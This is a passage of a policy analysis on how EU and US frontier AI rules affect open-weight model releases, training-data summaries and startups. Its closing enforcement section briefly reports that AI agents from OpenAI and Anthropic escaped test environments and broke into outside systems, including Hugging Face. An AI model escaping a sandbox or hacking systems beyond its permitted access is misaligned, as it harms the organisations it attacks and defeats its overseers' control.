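To meet the second condition, a developer must publish the weights and describe the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and limitations, and what another company needs to build it into a product. A decent model card would cover most of this description. The exemption has strict licence requirements, but it lets the developer keep the training data and code private.

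| Duty | Qualifying open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, security and incident reports | No | Yes |

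The European Commission's *Recital 104*, part of the Act's preamble, gives the reasons. Open release already makes a model fairly transparent, so separate documentation adds less. But the weights reveal little about what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright, so the duties covering those two matters remain. The preamble does not treat transparency and an open licence as enough to exempt a systemic-risk model. That makes sense, because describing a model clearly does not reduce the danger it poses.

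The Act does not apply at all to models developed solely for scientific research. It covers other models only if they are supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include free releases. Hugging Face's guide says hobbyists are probably outside the Act but calls the exact boundary a somewhat open question. EU guidance on product law treats occasional supplies by charities as non-commercial, but that may not cover a nonprofit that releases a new model every few months.

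A different exemption covers open-source AI *systems*, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls it surprisingly limited because it does not apply to high-risk or prohibited uses. So a startup that builds a hiring tool from an open model cannot avoid the rules for hiring tools by publishing its code.

### Hard cases

Suppose a startup releases an 8-billion-parameter model for non-commercial research only, hoping to sell a commercial version later. Because of that restriction, it loses the exemption and has all the ordinary duties of a general-purpose provider. A university that built the same model purely for research might have no duties, because the research exclusion depends on why someone developed the model. The startup could reduce its paperwork by loosening its licence, but it might lose its business as a result.

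Hardly any company reaches the 700-million-user limit in Meta's Llama licence, but the guidelines list user-scale limits among the terms that disqualify a licence from the exemption. Hugging Face's guide classes Llama 3 8B as non-exempt. Meta can easily afford the extra documents. A startup that trained a Llama model heavily enough to become a provider would probably lose the exemption too, because Meta's licence requires it to pass on Meta's terms.

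A company can publish its weights under Apache 2.0, sell optional hosting and support, and keep the exemption. It can also sell a premium version with more features, although a separate closed model would presumably need its own documents. The company loses the exemption if it charges businesses but lets academics use the model free, if the model does not work without paid support, or if people can get the model only through the company's own site and have to pay or view advertisements there. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the same interpretation. This condition is less threatening than it sounds, because many open-source software companies already earn their money from optional services.

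The guidelines allow a developer to verify users for security, but treat collecting personal data for other purposes in exchange for access much like charging money. Hack Apertus, a Swiss programme of coding events, tells participants to log in to Hugging Face and accept conditions before they download version 1.5 of the Swiss Apertus model. Whether this is compatible with the exemption depends on what the developers do with people's details.

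**An open-weight model above 10^25 FLOP.** A model this large cannot use the open-source exemption, whatever its licence allows. Hugging Face's August 2025 guide reported no known systemic-risk model under a free and open-source licence. The largest open-weight models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, had more restrictive terms. A year later, Thinking Machines' Inkling and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had both probably passed the threshold. If so, neither startup can use the exemption for these models.

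The Commission's method of counting compute slightly favours openness near this threshold. A developer that generates synthetic training data must count the compute used to generate it, including discarded samples, unless it publishes the data. A developer above the threshold can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and Hugging Face's guide suggests this option may suit very large models built mainly for research.

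### What small open developers had to do

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a small language model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 11 trillion tokens. Training took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the general-purpose threshold, and would cost about $275,000 at $2 per chip-hour on the chip assumed earlier. Because Hugging Face released the model on 8 July 2025, before the duties began, it could have waited until August 2027 to publish a training-data summary. But the first version of its *SmolLM3-3B Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is dated 25 July, one day after the Commission issued the template.

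The summary is about a thousand words long. It gives a contact address and the size, languages and most recent date of the training data. It also links to eight large public datasets and names the two Qwen models that generated some of the synthetic data. Hugging Face answers "no" to the questions about licensed data, private data, web crawling and user data. If one employee spent a week on the summary at $100 an hour, it cost $4,000, or about 1.5% of the cost of the computing. The week is a guess, because Hugging Face has not published how long the work took.

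SmolLM3 was also an easy case because Hugging Face had used datasets that others had already collected and documented. For copyright opt-outs, it could mostly refer to what they had done. A startup that runs its own web crawler has to list many of the sites it collected from and explain how it respected their opt-outs.

Apertus is a better test, because its developers trained much larger models. The Swiss AI Initiative, led by two public universities, released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in September 2025. Swisscom (2025) reported that they came with an Apache 2.0 licence, the training code, documentation of the datasets and intermediate versions of the weights. The larger model's 15 trillion training tokens imply about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a successor with 60% more compute would lose the exemption. Switzerland is outside the EU, so without the exemption the developers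 would have had to appoint a representative in the EU.

One summary covers four Apertus models. *Apertus*, from EPFL, one of the two universities that developed them, says the team took the Act's transparency duties into account during development. The team presumably had most of the information ready when it filled in the summary form, but keeping those records must have taken some work earlier.

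Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary available in January 2026, nearly six months after the duty to publish them began. They found four clearly labelled summaries, all from small or open developers: Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish open collaboration SpeakLeash and the image-generation company Bria AI. They also found a similar document from Microsoft. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Mistral.

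The big companies have since begun to publish. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the Irish group behind the study, lists 80 summaries and has graded 64 of them. Some of the grades are:

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
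| SpeakLeash, Bielik v3 | B+ | C+ |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling | C+ | C+ |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

The grades measure a document's quality, not whether it is legal. The researchers deducted marks when developers left optional fields blank, and developers that used only public or licensed data had fewer difficult questions to answer. SpeakLeash lost marks for describing some of its datasets by referring readers to outside papers. Pleias, which ranked highest, probably had no duty to file for these models. Its Baguettotron model has only about 320 million parameters and would need more than 50 trillion training tokens to reach the general-purpose threshold.

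Mistral did worse than much poorer developers such as SpeakLeash, so a lack of resources is unlikely to explain its results. In January, the researchers could find no summary from Mistral. Its five graded models each have a C in both columns, and two of its Devstral coding models are on the lab's list of missing summaries.

Blankvoort and his co-authors concluded in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that small teams could publish a summary "without being overburdened". That is plausible for the teams they studied, but they did not measure how long the work took, and their search would have missed any group that gave up on a release because of the form. The AI Accountability Lab later discussed its grades with the Swiss AI Initiative and Hugging Face. Its *Updates from Providers!* (2026) describes both conversations as very positive and mentions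 no complaint about cost, although they were mainly about quality.

The copyright policy may be the more lasting burden. Under the Code of Practice, a developer keeps a written policy, makes its crawler obey opt-outs and avoid known piracy sites, tries to stop the model from reproducing protected works, and gives rightsholders a way to complain. It does not have to publish the policy. A volunteer group can write the policy in a few days, but someone then has to answer complaints for as long as the model is available. If the group keeps training a released model on new data, it must also update the data summary at least every six months.

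On 29 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office did not name them. The AI Accountability Lab's list of missing summaries covers only 13 developers, most of them large or well known, so the requests probably reached some smaller companies too. The summary requirement is the clearest case of a frontier AI rule placing direct duties on small developers, and open developers are not exempt.

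### What open-source groups wanted in Europe

Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons, EleutherAI and two other groups sent EU legislators a joint list of requests in July 2023. The European Parliament had just proposed duties for all "foundation models", including open ones. The groups asked for lighter duties that took account of open development, assurance that sharing components in a public repository would not by itself bring someone under the AI Act, and a research exclusion that allowed limited real-world testing.

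The final Act gave them much of this. It sets lighter duties for models without systemic risk, and its preamble states that putting components in an open repository should not in itself count as making money from them. The research exclusion is less generous, since it ends if a developer puts a model on the market to test it.

Hugging Face's guide was favourable overall, telling open developers that the Act was "designed to facilitate or automate compliance" for them. One of its authors, Yacine Jernite, had worried in 2024 about SB 1047's effect on charities and research coalitions. *Open Source and AI*, by the French open-source consultancy inno3, is less favourable, arguing that the Act takes a narrow view of what "open source" means for AI.

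### The federal study of open weights

Section 4.6 of Biden's executive order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public about open weights and report to the president. The consultation had to cover both the danger of people removing a model's safeguards and the benefits of open models for research. Andreessen Horowitz was among those who commented in March 2024.

The task went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, which published its report on 30 July. NTIA's *Recommendations* concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open weights then, or to rule out restrictions later. The agency looked at *marginal* risk, the danger that open weights add to what people could already do with closed models and other tools. It argued that a ban would make it harder to gather the evidence needed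 to settle the question.

NTIA wanted the government to watch for specific dangers, decide in advance what level of risk would call for action, and intervene if a model reached that level. It paid particular attention to the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. If closed models began to give real help with biological weapons, for example, officials would have that long to act before anyone could download a model with the same ability. NTIA therefore suggested testing and, where appropriate, compulsory audits for the most capable *closed* models. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks.

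This was a good result for open developers. Ben Horowitz had feared in 2023 that the order would hurt open-source AI, but the study that the order commissioned advised against restrictions and recommended public support for open models. The report had no legal force, and it left open the option of requiring a licence before release or banning the release of some weights. Trump revoked the order six months after the report, before the government had done either.

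### SB 1047's committee and board seat

California tried to give open developers a say in how SB 1047 would work. The mid-2024 draft provided for an advisory committee on open-source AI to issue guidelines and advise officials on future policies, including possible tax credits. Wiener told critics that he had written and amended the bill "to offer protections for open source".

Andreessen Horowitz replied on 2 August that this was "just not true". The firm pointed out that the committee could not exempt anyone, and that the legislature would have to pass a separate bill to create any tax credit. It argued that because SB 1047 set minimum duties for every covered model, the committee could only add to the burdens on open ones. The committee's guidelines would not be binding, but a court might treat them as evidence of what a careful developer should do, and the attorney general might sue an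 open developer that had followed every other rule.

The firm was right that the committee itself protected nothing, but its claim that the committee could only make matters worse is less convincing. Guidelines on what someone releasing weights can reasonably do might have been an open developer's best defence if a court compared the developer with closed ones. The committee could also have advised the legislature to lighten the law's requirements. The bill's more useful protections were in other clauses, such as the limit on the shutdown duty.

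The final text dropped the committee and reserved one of the nine seats on the new Board of Frontier Models for a member of the open-source community. The board would have approved changes to the compute thresholds, so the seat would have carried some influence over which developers the law covered in later years. But the other eight members could have outvoted that person. The bill also did not require the member to represent small developers, so an engineer who worked on Meta's Llama could presumably have taken the seat.

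### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act neither exempt open models nor impose extra duties on them. In SB 53, "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights triggers the same report as launching a chatbot. California's Department of Technology must consider the views of the open-source community, among others, when it recommends changes to the law's definitions.

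The same wording can affect open and closed developers differently. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover the security of unreleased weights, which matters much less once anyone can download the model. The deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so a developer is not late merely because it failed to notice what someone else did with a copy. If Reflection AI trained an open model with more than 10^26 operations while its revenue was still below $500 million, it would have to publish the same seven pieces of information as a closed competitor of its size.

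## What happened to open releases and startups

The last premise of the charge is that frontier AI rules hurt startups that no rule covers. According to this argument, the rules make releasing weights more expensive or risky, so large laboratories keep their models to themselves, and startups lose the models they build on. Any of these steps could fail. A laboratory might accept the added expense or risk and release its weights anyway. If it stopped releasing them, startups might download another developer's model.

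### Which rules could have had an effect

SB 1047 never became law, and New York's RAISE Act starts in January 2027, so no laboratory has had to comply with either. The rules that have applied are Biden's order in 2024, the EU duties from August 2025 and SB 53 from January 2026. A company could also have kept a model closed because it feared a law that never passed.

Compliance can push a laboratory towards closed models only if a rule makes open release more expensive than closed release. Neither Biden's order nor SB 53 required extra reports for open models. Below 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act's partial exemption slightly favours open release.

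The EU's duties for systemic-risk models are the most likely exception, since a company that cannot monitor its users after release has to do more beforehand. SB 53 could have a similar but weaker effect on large developers. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own safety framework, its lawyers may become more nervous about a release it cannot reverse.

### Open releases from 2023 to 2026

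The table lists major releases by companies that had, or probably had, duties under at least one of these rules by 2026. It also includes Meta's decision to keep a model closed.

| Date | Model | Weights | What the developer said |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Meta, Llama 2 | Open | Wider access and more outside testing |
| July 2024 | Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | Open | Avoids dependence on rivals' closed platforms |
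| September 2024 | Meta, Llama 3.2 models that handle images | Open, except in the EU | European regulators were unpredictable |
| April 2025 | Meta, Llama 4 | Open, except in the EU | Openness is good for developers and for Meta |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, gpt-oss | Open | Wider access and American leadership |
| December 2025 | Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Open | Puts AI in developers' hands |
| April 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark | Closed | Hoped to open later versions |
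| August 2026 | Meta, Muse Glimmer | Open | Prevents a concentration of power |
| October 2026 | Reflection AI, Beam | Open | Costs businesses less than many competitors |
| October 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark Open | Open | Suits coding and long tasks |

Open releases did not stop when the rules took effect. OpenAI published gpt-oss three days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. Thinking Machines released Inkling and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Meta announced its return to open models eight days after the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties. This timing does not show that the rules encouraged openness, since companies prepare releases months in advance.

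Mistral is a European startup, so the Act applies in its home market. In July 2025 it joined other European companies in asking the EU to pause the law for two years. It then signed the Code of Practice, and in December it released Mistral Large 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence. This licence is more open than the one for its predecessor, Mistral Large 2, which allowed only research and non-commercial use.

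The timeline is less informative about SB 53, because no open-weight model is publicly known to exceed 10^26 FLOP. In August 2025, Elon Musk promised an open release of xAI's Grok-3 within about six months. Such a release would be a much better test.

### Why Meta closed a model and then opened it

Meta's shift away from open releases is the most important evidence for the indirect claim, because so many startups had built on Llama. In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that very advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Fortune (2026) noted that it was even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, since only selected partners could use it from their own software.

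When Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code would hold back frontier models in Europe and the companies that wanted to build on them. This is almost exactly the indirect claim, and Meta was the company best placed to make it come true. But Kaplan was predicting an effect on Europe, whereas Meta closed Muse Spark to developers everywhere.

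The Next Web (2026) offered a simpler explanation, that Meta no longer wanted to share its technical advances with rivals while it was trying to catch up. Llama had fallen behind, and Meta had delayed Behemoth, the largest version of Llama 4. Zuckerberg had also spent heavily on a new laboratory, which gave him an obvious reason to seek more revenue from its work.

Safety is a plausible reason too. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that the company's safeguards reduced catastrophic risks enough for release "in Meta AI", its own assistant. Some of those safeguards work only while Meta runs the model, so they would not have protected a downloaded copy.

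In August 2026, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would resume some open releases. In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he said it was doing so now because the new laboratory was "up and running". He complained that American laboratories face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and asked the government to protect distillation. He also warned that any policy delaying American releases by even a month could be dangerous. He did not name SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU AI Act as a reason Meta had kept a model closed.

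Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the smaller Muse Glimmer was released immediately and that a version of Muse Spark would follow. That version, Muse Spark Open, was released on 15 October with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. By the usual rule of thumb, it would pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 40 trillion training tokens and the American threshold of 10^26 after about 400 trillion. It is therefore probably close to or above the EU threshold and well below the American one.

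Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave the open version extra safety training, because other people can modify it and run it themselves, and checked it against the company's own release criteria. Releasing the model openly created this extra work, which may have caused part of the six-month delay. Outsiders cannot tell whether Meta would have done less without the EU Act or SB 53. Meta had published a voluntary framework for such decisions in February 2025, before either law applied.

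Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta launched two models that were more capable than it, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept both closed, according to AFP's *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). Meta made these different choices under the same laws. The laws could explain the difference only if the Wonder models crossed a threshold that Muse Spark Open did not, and Meta has not published their training compute. An ordinary commercial strategy of selling the best model and giving away the next best explains it just as well. Zuckerberg told an interviewer that not everything Meta does is open source, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*.

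### OpenAI goes the other way

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models, its first release of large language model weights since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) said that the company wanted to widen access and encourage other countries to build on American technology. It also praised the White House's AI Action Plan, which had endorsed open weights two weeks earlier. Federal encouragement may have helped, but OpenAI had already announced in the spring, months before the plan, that it intended to release an open model.

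Sam Altman had delayed the release in July to allow more safety tests. *OpenAI publishes new open models*, from heise online, reports that OpenAI fine-tuned the models for malicious purposes, including in biology, to see how dangerous they became. Critics of SB 1047 had said that no developer could know what reasonable care required for open weights. OpenAI found at least one sensible, expensive answer without being legally required to.

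The larger gpt-oss model took about 2.1 million H100-hours to train, or roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the rate assumed earlier. That is under a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and the Apache licence probably qualifies the model for the open-source exemption. The release carried close to the lightest legal duties OpenAI could have chosen, so it is weak evidence about how the heavier duties affect openness.

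OpenAI's gpt-oss was also weaker than its best closed model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary critical of holding back open models, argues that OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was behind GPT-5, which came out two days later. If laboratories withhold their best weights out of their own caution as well as for profit, repealing the rules would not necessarily give startups better models to download.

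### Apple, Meta and the European Union

In its August 2024 letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz cited Apple and Meta as a precedent for laboratories cutting off a whole market. It said both had just decided not to offer AI models on their devices and platforms in the EU "because of the EU's regulations". The firm found this especially worrying because SB 1047 resembled the EU AI Act, for example in its definition of AI. Both companies had withheld products in Europe, but neither had blamed the AI Act.

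When Apple held back three features from the European Union in 2024, it blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open parts of their systems to rivals. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Features Not Coming to European Union at Launch* (2024) quotes the company's statement, and DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024) gives the same reason. Two of the three features, iPhone Mirroring and a screen-sharing tool, were not AI models. Apple never offered the weights of these products for startups to build on, and it brought its AI features to European iPhones the following spring.

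Meta's case is much closer to the firm's argument. In July 2024 the company said it would release new Llama models that could handle images, video and audio, but not in the EU. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta's problem was with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's privacy law, not with the AI Act. Meta had been ordered to pause training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and privacy regulators from across the region then sent it dozens of questions. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* notes that text-only models, including Llama 3.1, stayed available.

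Meta's licence for its new multimodal models gave no rights to EU-based companies, including startups, though developers elsewhere could download the same weights for free. Axios reported that the decision might also stop foreign companies from using the models in products they sold in Europe. In 2025 the exclusion covered the whole Llama 4 family, because those models handled images as well as text.

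This is the best evidence that regulation can cause the kind of harm the indirect claim describes. It is more convincing than a count of releases because it compares the same model, from the same developer and at the same date, in different places. The comparison with Britain is even more informative because British privacy law is nearly identical to the GDPR, yet Meta planned to launch there. Meta said that EU regulators took far longer to explain what the law required. Slow and uncertain enforcement can apparently deter an open release even where the text of the law does not.

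The firm was right that a large laboratory might withhold open weights from a whole region, but it blamed the wrong law. It could fairly have warned that vague duties in SB 1047 might lead Meta to treat California like the EU. Even that comparison is imperfect, because Meta is headquartered in California and could not have avoided the bill simply by refusing Californian customers.

### The effect of rules that never arrived

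In 2026 Andreessen Horowitz made a different argument, which does not depend on any rule taking effect. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) wrote that talk of licensing and bans after ChatGPT's launch "likely cast a shadow" over open development. Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, had also signed its letter to Wiener. He and Perault asked why a developer would choose an open model if it carried extra legal risk, and they partly blamed the hesitation for China's lead.

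Uncertainty about future rules could plausibly have affected developers' plans. Training a large model takes many months, and a company planning one in early 2024 could not have known that California would drop the shutdown duty for downloaded copies or that Newsom would veto the bill. Ramaswamy and Perault also point out that the federal study of open weights might have recommended restrictions. But they name no company that cancelled a model or kept one closed because of this uncertainty.

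The order of events does not fit their argument very well. Meta released Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 405B when American restrictions on open weights seemed most likely, and Llama 3.1 405B came out while SB 1047 was before the Assembly. Restrictions then became less likely. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and the Biden administration left open weights out of its new export controls in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order that month, and his AI Action Plan promoted open models in July. Meta became more closed after these events.

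Companies' decisions can lag behind political changes, and OpenAI's return to open weights fits the argument about regulation better than Meta's departure does. Fear of regulation may also have affected smaller companies that never announced a model, which would leave no public record. But competition and safety explain the timing of the departure by Meta, the largest American supplier of open weights, better than regulation does.

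Other fears have since replaced the old ones. In July 2026, Nvidia signed an open letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary review of advanced models before release, and his administration missed its own deadline for announcing the details, Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* reports. Any measure of SB 53's effect on releases in 2026 would have to separate it from that order's effect. The separate pressure on Chinese open-weight models in 2026 comes mainly from national-security worries and lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic against large-scale distillation, which Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) mentions.

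### What startups build on now

Startups had fewer strong American models to download after Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, but Chinese companies still gave them plenty to choose from. Ramaswamy and Perault write that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones, and that open Chinese models accounted for up to 30% of all AI use in some weeks of 2025.

Both figures may be unrepresentative. The 80% seems to come from a remark by one of the firm's partners about startups seeking its investment, which are not a random sample. The 30% comes from a study with OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Its customers like to switch between models, and its data includes little of what large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Google. Still, Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 for its coding models shows that even a rich American startup is willing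 to build on Chinese weights.

A startup that lost Llama could download Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi, often with a more permissive licence. This largely refutes the last step of the indirect claim, that fewer American releases would leave startups short of open models. But startups whose customers refuse Chinese software, such as some government contractors, still depend heavily on American releases.

American startups have begun to supply such models themselves. Mint reports that Arcee AI, a little-known company in San Francisco, bet much of its remaining cash on one 33-day training run in late 2025. Arcee trained a model with about 13 billion active parameters on roughly 17 trillion tokens, which implies 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The threshold in SB 53 is about 75 times higher. Poolside released a new version of its open Laguna models in July 2026, the same month as Inkling.

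Reflection AI followed on 5 October with Beam, an open model that it says performs about as well on reasoning tests as GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026) reports that the company had held talks to raise $2.5 billion and signed deals worth billions for computing power. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports more than 40 partners at launch, including Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and MiniMax cut their prices that week.

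The field remains narrow, however. Nvidia has invested in Reflection, Poolside and Thinking Machines, and Mint found little American open-weight development outside Nvidia and the companies it backs. Nvidia profits when more people run models on their own chips, so it has reasons to fund open weights regardless of the law. Its funding could therefore hide a regulatory burden that would have kept other investors away from these startups. But the companies' known difficulties are the cost of computing and Chinese competition, and a report containing seven pieces of information is a trivial burden compared with either.

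### Funding and relocation

Andreessen Horowitz predicted that developers would leave California rather than comply with SB 1047. In its letter, the firm noted that the state ranked ninth in the country for new technology businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. It also noted that Apple, Tesla and a successor to Hewlett-Packard had announced moves or expansions elsewhere in 2020 or 2021.

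These figures cannot measure the effect of frontier AI rules, because Wiener did not introduce SB 1047 until February 2024. The job losses came amid layoffs across the industry, after companies had overhired during the pandemic and interest rates had risen. At most, the figures suggest that California already had a reputation for being expensive and difficult.

Investment in AI has since boomed in California. Crunchbase, which tracks startup funding, counted about $114 billion invested in AI companies worldwide in 2024 and about $200 billion in 2025. Roughly $120 billion of the 2025 total went to the San Francisco Bay Area. That total is a poor guide to how small companies were doing, because nearly half of it went to OpenAI, which raised $40 billion, and Anthropic, which raised $16.5 billion. SB 53 was written to cover both companies. The boom also doesn't prove that the law did no harm,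 since Newsom signed it only in late September and investors might have put in even more without it.

In Europe, AI funding rose from about $10 billion in 2024 to about $17.5 billion in 2025, according to Crunchbase. Mistral alone raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Europe's total is far below California's, as it was before the Act. European startups have long had smaller pension funds to draw on, fewer large technology companies to buy them, and two dozen national legal systems to deal with. A fair comparison would need companies of similar size on both sides of a threshold, and hardly any startups are near one.

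In a 2022 survey of 113 European AI startups, organised by the German initiative appliedAI with other national groups, 16% (about 18 companies) said they were considering giving up AI development or leaving the EU because of the proposed AI Act. However, companies can consider such steps without taking them. Their worries also centred on the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, which are separate from the duties for general-purpose models.

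At least one technology company, the Dutch messaging and marketing software business Bird, said in February 2025 that it would move most of its operations out of Europe. Its chief executive, Robert Vis, blamed regulation that blocked innovation in AI and the difficulty of hiring skilled people. His complaint deserves to be taken seriously as a judgement on Europe's business climate, but the duties for general-purpose AI models were still six months away, and Bird was not known for training large models.

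No startup is publicly known to have moved, or to have delayed or cancelled a model, because of Biden's reporting duty or SB 53. Companies can leave California for other reasons. When Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that SpaceX and X would move to Texas, he blamed a state law about transgender pupils, and a month later he endorsed SB 1047. The lack of known cases does not prove there were none, because a small startup may have given up without telling anyone. Stronger evidence is that the firms campaigning against these rules have not produced such a case, though they had every reason to publicise one.

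### Whom enforcement has reached

Enforcement began after most of the duties took effect, and nobody is publicly known to have paid a fine yet under the frontier AI rules. In Europe, the Commission's most serious inquiries concern OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

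KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two formal requests for information each and received their answers on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission now plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps in December, though this could slip to January. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

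These cases may settle how far the Act's research exemption reaches, which could eventually matter to smaller developers. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. On that reading, the rules are unlikely to affect a startup that tests its models offline, but might affect one that runs an experimental agent on the open web.

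Small developers have more reason to notice the AI Office's August requests to more than 30 companies about missing training-data summaries. Still, a request for information is much less serious than a fine, and a company can presumably satisfy this one by publishing the summary it already owed.

In California, the public cannot sue a developer for breaking SB 53's reporting duties, as The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied it. No lawsuit or penalty under the act has become public. Wiener, the act's author, also said in February that it was too soon to judge whether the law worked, according to Broadband Breakfast's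 *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).
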